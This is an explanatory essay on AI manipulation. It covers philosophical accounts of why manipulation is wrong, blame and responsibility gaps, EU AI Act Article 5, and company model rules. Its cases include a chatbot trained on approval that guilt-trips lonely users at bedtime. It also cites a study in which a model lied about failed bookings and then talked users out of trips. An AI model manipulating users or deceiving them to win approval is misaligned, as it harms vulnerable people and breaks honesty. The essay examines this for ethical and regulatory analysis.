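Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between the parties. People can break such terms without meaning to, as when a bank loses a customer's money through a clerical error. If a company offers its assistant as a supportive companion, users can reasonably expect the assistant not to make them feel guilty for going to bed. If it does, the company has let them down, whatever the company intended. On this account, someone must still have a relationship with the user, but having made a promise or raised an expectation is enough.

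### Is manipulation itself the problem?

Sophie Gibert thinks that all these explanations misidentify what makes manipulation wrong. In her 2023 paper, she argues for what she calls the Reductive View, that wrongful manipulation is always wrong because it infringes some other right, never because it is manipulation. In the paper's opening, which appears in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4*, she writes that these are rights against interference, but not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

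*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) relies on cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse and seems to do nothing wrong. A saleswoman shows a customer the expensive suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe so that the opponent will take foolish risks. A police negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his insecurity about his masculinity, and nobody owes the hostage taker an apology afterwards.

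Parmer replies that people do argue about whether such sales and sporting tactics are acceptable. Even if they are, manipulation could still be wrong by default, meaning wrong unless something exempts or outweighs it. Locking people up is normally wrong, even though nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for that either. In basketball, the exemption could come from conventions that make the game better for everyone. This reply seems to help the lonely user's case, because she never agreed to conventions that let the assistant try to keep her from going to bed.

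The Reductive View also leaves unclear which rights people have. In an example Gibert discusses, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is short. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that without a general theory of such rights, Gibert has no good reason to accept a right not to be misled while rejecting a right not to be manipulated.

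Gibert's view suits machine influence well in one respect, because people can infringe rights by accident, as when a hiker strays onto private land. The mother who paid the fraudster had a right to her own money, and the shop's customers perhaps had a right to end a contract without unreasonable trouble. It is harder to name a right that protects the lonely user's bedtime. If she has none, Gibert would have to say that the assistant's replies were unfortunate but wronged no one. Even if she has one, the replies can infringe it only if somebody is answerable for the assistant, since an event nobody answers for, such as a hailstorm, can't infringe rights.

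Cohen (2025) disagrees with the common assumption for a different reason. He thinks manipulation is often bad but not inherently bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says it isn't even typically bad, and only seems so because people think of the most extreme examples. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case. He also calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand one another where argument would fail or make things worse. One of his examples is a cheerful "Good morning!" to a grouchy landlord whose goodwill one needs.

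Treating people a little like machines needn't be disrespectful. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, argues that being polite and protecting privacy often require manipulation. If he is right, a chatbot that breaks bad news gently or changes an embarrassing subject needs no special excuse. A developer who tried to remove every manipulative element from its replies would make it ruder but no more respectful.

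But even if most human manipulation is harmless, most manipulation by software may not be. Someone who manipulates a landlord has to deal with him again, and most people stop when they notice that they are upsetting a friend. Training on a score includes no such restraint unless the developer builds one in.

### An app that nags about medicine

Maria has high blood pressure and has decided to take a pill every evening. She often puts it off and then falls asleep on the sofa, so she installs an app to remind her. The app tries different messages and keeps those that get her to tap "taken". It starts with "Time for your pill". After a month, it sends a message every ten minutes, with a cartoon heart that looks sadder each time. The app's developer never planned the sad heart. Maria used to take 18 pills in a 30-day month, and now she takes 28.

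If harm were the only thing wrong with manipulation, Maria would have nothing to complain about. On the mistake account, the nagging doesn't manipulate her, because it gets her to do what she already judges best. But if the heart makes her feel that she is hurting something, it induces a mistake, even though the mistake does her good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Most people would probably say that he was right to do it, but that it would have been better to find another way. On that view, the benefit outweighs the wrong without removing it. A defender of autonomy could say that Irving briefly undermines Tonya's autonomy to protect it in the long run.

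Maria's case seems more innocent than Tonya's because Maria chose the app, not because it does more good. She is like the person in another of Cohen's examples who sets their alarm clock ten minutes fast to get out of bed. Suppose Maria's employer installs the app on her phone without asking. She takes the same 28 pills, but now she has a complaint, and Renzo can explain it by saying that the employer has imposed an end on her, even though she shares that end. Now suppose she installs the app herself, but the pills don't lower her blood pressure at all. She gets no benefit, but the nagging still doesn't seem to have wronged her. So her consent removes the wrong, much more than the benefit does.

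Consent to a goal isn't consent to every method, though. Maria asked for reminders, but she might feel differently about a message telling her that her daughter will grow up without a mother. Dowding and Oprea propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. We could similarly ask whether Maria would keep the sad heart if the app told her exactly why it was there. If she would, there is little to object to. The lonely user wanted an assistant, but she might well switch it off if it told her why it sounded hurt.

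Maria may also change her mind. If the pills make her dizzy and she decides to skip them until she has seen her doctor, the app will keep sending its most effective messages, which will now work against her. This is Sunstein's point about outsiders. The app was useful because it sent messages whatever her mood, but it can't distinguish a mood from a decision, so it needs a pause button that works the first time she presses it.

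### Who could be blamed for what

If a café owner mops the floor and a customer slips, how much we blame the owner depends on what he had in mind:

- He *intended* it if he wanted the customer, a business rival, to fall.
- He *foresaw* it if he only wanted a clean floor but knew that somebody was bound to fall.
- He was *reckless* if he knew that somebody might fall and couldn't be bothered to put out a sign.
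- He was *negligent* if the danger never occurred to him, although it would have occurred to any careful owner.

If a pipe burst a moment earlier and nobody could have known, he isn't to blame at all. The table shows how these distinctions apply to the test cases.

| Case | Deployer | Developer | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster's texts | The fraudster intended the deception and the payment | Foresaw that some people would use its chatbot for fraud; reckless if it left out reasonable safeguards | Wrote the texts |
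| Cancellation page | The manager was negligent if he should have checked the page, and reckless if he ignored a warning | Reckless if it knew that its software finds such pages and didn't tell its clients; negligent if it should have found out | Selected the page |
| Assistant and lonely users | The company was negligent if it should have tested how the assistant treats lonely people, and reckless if it knew the risk and released the assistant anyway | The same company | Wrote the replies |

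In the fraud case, the developer isn't to blame merely because it could foresee the fraud. If 100 million people use a chatbot and one in 100,000 of them tries to commit fraud with it, 1,000 people will try, and the developer can be practically certain of this in advance. Telephone companies can be just as certain that people will use their phones for fraud. Whether the developer is to blame depends on what it could have done about the fraud and how much this would have hindered honest users. Blaming the developer doesn't mean blaming the fraudster any less, since blame isn't a fixed amount that they have to share.

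We probably can't blame the systems themselves. They can cause harm without being to blame for it, as a wet floor can. When we blame people, we expect them to understand the complaint and perhaps to apologise and change. Monti, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, argues that chatbots adapt to what users write but don't reflect on their own conduct and correct it according to norms. A chatbot can produce an apology, and its developer can retrain it, but neither is quite the same as the chatbot accepting that it was wrong. Someone who thinks AI systems have real beliefs and desires may be less sure that they can't be blamed. Even then, blaming the assistant wouldn't excuse the company, just as blaming a rude waiter doesn't excuse a restaurant that trained him to be rude.

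### When nobody intended or foresaw it

Perhaps, then, nobody is responsible. The company neither intended nor foresaw the hurt replies, the users who pressed the thumbs-up button didn't know what they were encouraging, and the assistant can't answer for anything. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt make the worry more general in their chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, a collection edited by Jongepier and Klenk. They argue that when systems manipulate people by maximising engagement, the manipulation emerges from the whole arrangement and can't be traced to any individual's intentions.

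One reply is that failing to check can itself be a fault. Nobody at the company foresaw that the assistant would sound hurt at bedtime, but they could be at fault without predicting anything that specific, just as the owner of a dog known to bite can be at fault without knowing whom it will bite. Anyone who trains a system on approval can expect it to find whatever wins approval, and can ask what that might be for the people who are easiest to influence.

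Philosophers disagree about what the company would be to blame for. Goodrich discusses people who are culpably ignorant, which means they do something wrong without realising it but are to blame for the earlier act or omission that left them ignorant. Suppose the company decides in March to skip its tests on lonely users, and in June the assistant starts keeping them up at night. "Liberals" in this debate would blame the company only for skipping the tests, while "conservatives" would also blame it fully for the harm in June, as if it had known. Goodrich prefers the "moderate" view that such people are to blame for the later wrong to some degree, though perhaps not fully.

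The difference matters if a second company skips the same tests but, by luck, its assistant treats lonely people well. Liberals have to say that the two companies are equally to blame. That may be right about how careless they were, but it would be awkward to tell the first company's users. Moderates can say that the first company has more to answer for, even though it did not mean to hurt anyone.

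The reply about checking also applies to the shop, where perhaps no single team knew enough to see that customers would have trouble cancelling. But somebody decided how the shop divides its work, and could have assigned one person to try cancelling a subscription every month. If leaving out that check was unreasonable, whoever ran the shop is at fault, even though no team did anything wrong.

This doesn't close the gap completely. A company might test its assistant carefully, including on lonely people, and still miss a problem that no reasonable test would have found. In that case it did nothing wrong in releasing the assistant, and what happened to the lonely user was more like the hailstorm. Calling the company negligent just because we want someone to blame would remove one of the reasons for testing carefully. Whether the law should make a blameless company pay is a separate question.

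Even though the company is blameless for the past, once it learns what its assistant has been doing, it should tell the users and change how the assistant replies. Similarly, if a shelf collapses on a dinner guest through nobody's fault, the host still fetches a bandage and takes down the other shelves. If the company reads the journalist's report and leaves the assistant as it is because lonely users are good for business, it can no longer say that it didn't know.

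## How laws and company rules define AI manipulation

If the company leaves the assistant as it is, the lonely user may want to know whether it is breaking the law. In the European Union, that depends mainly on Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has prohibited some manipulative AI since February 2025. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The prohibition applies only if all of these conditions hold:

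1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
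4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act doesn't define the three kinds of technique. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) provide definitions, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

### Three kinds of technique

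The Commission counts images that flash up too briefly to notice as subliminal techniques. It also includes influence when people aren't aware of how it works or how it affects their decisions. This is close to the hidden influence account, and it too can cover harmless influences. For example, an AI system that arranged the prices on a menu might count as using a subliminal technique. It would still be legal, because the arrangement wouldn't significantly harm anyone.

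Purposefully manipulative techniques are those that are designed or "objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. The Commission includes influence that people recognise but can't control or resist, so a guilt trip could qualify even if its target knows what is happening.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. Like Judith Simon, the Commission doesn't require an intention to deceive. But it makes an exception for chatbots that get things wrong incidentally, particularly if the developer has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. The exception would probably cover a chatbot that wrongly told someone there was a seahorse emoji.

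### "Purposefully" and "effect"

The wording of the prohibition seems inconsistent about whether manipulation must be intentional, since "purposefully" suggests that it must be and "or the effect" suggests that it need not be.

One way to reconcile them is to read "purposefully" as describing the technique and "effect" as describing the result. Suppose a shop fills its app with false countdown clocks to raise sales and never considers whether customers will decide badly. It chose the technique on purpose, but the distortion is only an effect. On this reading, the second and third conditions could both hold for the shop but not for the flattering assistant, because nobody chose guilt as a technique.

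The Commission reads the Act more broadly, writing that the prohibition also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples, or because the people whose feedback trains it approve of such techniques, which is more or less what happened to the assistant. The objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the developer, the deployer or the system itself, which may have implicit objectives that nobody programmed. This closely resembles functional intention, or Klenk's idea that an influence can have a purpose nobody intended.

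An exception applies if the manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the developer has taken appropriate measures against significant harms that are reasonably likely. The first requirement resembles the explanatory condition, since it separates tactics that training kept because they worked from accidents. The second is odder, because it implies that an accident can become "purposeful" if the developer was careless. Like the view that a machine manipulates if its designer was careless, this makes more sense as a way to decide whom to fine than as an account of manipulation.

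Courts may not agree with the Commission. The same guidelines state that the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high, and a company could argue that a narrow interpretation gives "purposefully" its ordinary meaning. The words "or the effect" would still matter under that interpretation, contrary to what the Commission might argue, because a company can choose a technique on purpose without intending the distortion, as in the example of the countdown clocks.

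### Informed decisions and significant harm

To make an informed decision, as the Commission defines it, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might be affecting them. The last requirement is hard to meet. The lonely user would have to know that the assistant might make her feel guilty, which even the company didn't know at first.

Authorities normally ask how a technique would affect an average person, a standard borrowed from consumer law. This standard can miss manipulation that affects only a few people. When only 2% of users are vulnerable, as in one of Williams and Carroll's experiments, the average user gets ordinary, useful help. The Commission therefore suggests considering the average member of the group that a system targets, or even particular individuals if the manipulation is highly personalised. It also notes that, in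 consumer law, accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts people's decisions, which could help the customer who bought a warranty because of the flooded kitchen.

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on things like how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Small harms can also add up over time.

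The harm condition limits the prohibition more than any other. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. This is legal under Article 5 because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. A companion app that becomes more engaging by seeming human is also legal if it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. So the Act doesn't prohibit manipulation as such. People who think that manipulation wrongs its target even when it does them good will find this unsatisfying, but without the condition, the law would also have to deal with trivial flattery by chatbots.

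### The test cases under Article 5

| Condition | Fraudster's texts | Cancellation page | Assistant and lonely users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an AI system? | Yes | Unclear: software that only compares sales may be too simple | Yes |
| Does it use a prohibited kind of technique? | Yes: deception | Perhaps: customers notice the pressure but may be unable to resist it | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
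| Does it impair an informed decision? | Yes | Doubtful: customers know what they are giving up | Probably |
| Is significant harm likely? | Yes, if the payment is large | Probably not, if each customer loses £120 | Not from one late night, but perhaps from months of isolation |

The fraudster is already breaking ordinary fraud laws, so the AI Act matters more for the chatbot's developer. The developer's legal position depends largely on whether it could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

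The cancellation page is a matter for consumer law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices, and the Commission notes that the directive applies even when the harm isn't significant. The Digital Services Act also prohibits "dark patterns", designs that mislead or pressure users, but only on online platforms. A shop that sells its own subscriptions probably isn't one.

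Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission explicitly excludes loneliness, on the grounds that anyone can be lonely, though it adds that exploiting loneliness may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). Both provisions would protect a lonely twelve-year-old, because Article 5(1)(b) covers vulnerabilities due to age.

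### Criticisms of the wording

Some critics wanted the Act to define its terms. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), commenting on the European Parliament's June 2023 draft in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed identifying purposefully manipulative techniques by incentive, intent and covertness, three of the four dimensions in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They accepted that covertness is only a rough guide, because people can know that someone is manipulating them by making them feel guilty.

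They drew on Hal Ashton's work to define intent. He says a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted differently, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. This definition is more precise than "objectively aim", but it covers fewer cases. For example, an assistant that sounds hurt purely out of habit doesn't predict that anyone will feel guilty, so by this definition it doesn't intend the guilt. The Commission's reading could still cover that assistant, because it learned the habit from users' approval.

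Franklin and colleagues also objected that the draft protected people's behaviour but not their preferences. A system might change what someone likes today and affect what she does only much later. The recommender that gives a gardener a taste for angry political videos has changed her preferences, but it is hard to point to a decision it distorted. The final text still refers to behaviour and decisions. The Commission also counts interference with how people form opinions and beliefs, but someone would still have to connect the new taste to a later decision and a significant harm.

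Their own definition of an informed decision also has problems. It requires "full comprehension" of the relevant information, which hardly anyone has even for an ordinary purchase such as a washing machine. It also requires that nobody used manipulative techniques. Any decision that such a technique influenced would automatically be uninformed, so asking whether the technique had impaired the decision would add almost nothing.

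*Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) suggests that, if the law requires a chatbot to have an intention, it might come from the designer, the product's stated purpose, the user, or the effects that someone could have foreseen. The companion app Replika, for example, advertised an "actual emotional connection", so emotional attachment was part of its stated purpose. The choice of source matters for the flattering assistant. Its designers wanted it to be helpful, the company sells it as a conversational assistant, and its users wanted company, so an intention to make lonely people feel guilty could come only from the foreseeable effects.

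Krook thinks the Act in effect treats intention as reasonable foreseeability, which he calls circular because a developer then intends whatever it could have foreseen. But he relies on a passage from the Parliament's draft. On the Commission's reading of the final text, the developer doesn't have to intend the distortion, and foreseeability matters only when authorities ask whether the developer could have prevented the harm. This seems the better way to put it. If a café owner should have known that someone would slip, we would call him negligent rather than say he intended the fall.

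Krook's worry about causation is harder to answer. He discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow believes he would still be alive without those conversations, but he was already in despair, and it would be hard to prove what the chatbot contributed. The Commission asks only for a "plausible" causal link and accepts that psychological harm can accumulate, which makes proof easier. But a regulator would still have to show that the conversations plausibly led someone to a decision he wouldn't otherwise have made, which can be hard even with a complete record of them.

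### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

Authorities have had little time to test these prohibitions. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the rules for enforcing them apply only from 2 August 2026. Most member states that took part in the consultation saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, largely because they had little experience with it. No authority seems to have announced a decision under Article 5(1)(a) yet.

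The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. It kept the ban on manipulation and added prohibitions on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

The new prohibitions deal with unintended results more clearly than Article 5(1)(a) does. They apply to developers that intend their systems to produce such material, and to developers that haven't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it when it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome. Deployers break the rule only if producing the material is their purpose.

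A similar rule might work for manipulation. Testers could have a simulated lonely user say "good night" to the assistant a thousand times. If the assistant kept sounding hurt and the company had done nothing about it, nobody would need to argue about the word "purposefully". But guilt trips are much harder to recognise than intimate images, so the rule would still need a definition of manipulation.

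### A right not to be manipulated

Sunstein doubts that any single definition will cover everything we call manipulation. He intends his own definitions to cover a set of important cases, and says they aren't exhaustive. Lawmakers can still prohibit particular practices without defining the whole category.

This is roughly how Sunstein would give legal force to a right not to be manipulated. A general ban would be vague and too broad, so he would start with practices that take people's money or time without their genuine consent. One of his examples of possible manipulation is a hotel that advertises rooms for "just $200 a night" and doesn't mention $90 in compulsory fees. A regulator can make the hotel show the full price without first deciding whether omitting the fees bypasses anyone's reason. It could also require shops to make cancelling a subscription as easy as starting one.

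The drawback is that software can find tactics that aren't on the list. When Williams and Carroll stopped a model from learning to lie about failed bookings, it learned to talk users out of their trips instead. Similarly, if a law prohibited only known tricks, the shop's software might replace a tedious cancellation page with one that makes customers feel guilty. Specific rules therefore seem to need a general standard behind them, even an approximate one.

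### What the companies' own rules look for

AI companies also write rules about manipulation and often revise them. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, in the version published in January 2026, mainly treats manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Claude may influence people with evidence and argument, or by appealing to their emotions when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses. The condition on emotional appeals is close to Noggle's view that emotions should fit the situation. The constitution also has a test for hidden influence, under which something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them. These rules cover Claude's own conduct, so a request to write fraudulent texts falls under separate rules about harm.

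The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more weight on purpose. They prohibit models from pursuing their own agenda by steering users through psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts or selective emphasis. A chatbot that gave a voter accurate but one-sided facts to serve its own agenda would break this rule. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance that focuses more on effects and discourages replies that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the model.

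The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers what models can do rather than how they should behave. It sets a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The threshold depends almost entirely on effects. It suits a company deciding which models need stronger safeguards, but it doesn't classify individual messages. An assistant that kept a few thousand lonely people awake at night would probably fall far below it.

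Anthropic's test for hidden influence relies on a model noticing what it is doing. The test could stop a model that plans to make someone feel guilty, because the model would have to admit the plan. It is less likely to stop an assistant that sounds hurt out of habit. If asked whether it would be comfortable explaining its reply, that assistant might sincerely answer that it was only being friendly.
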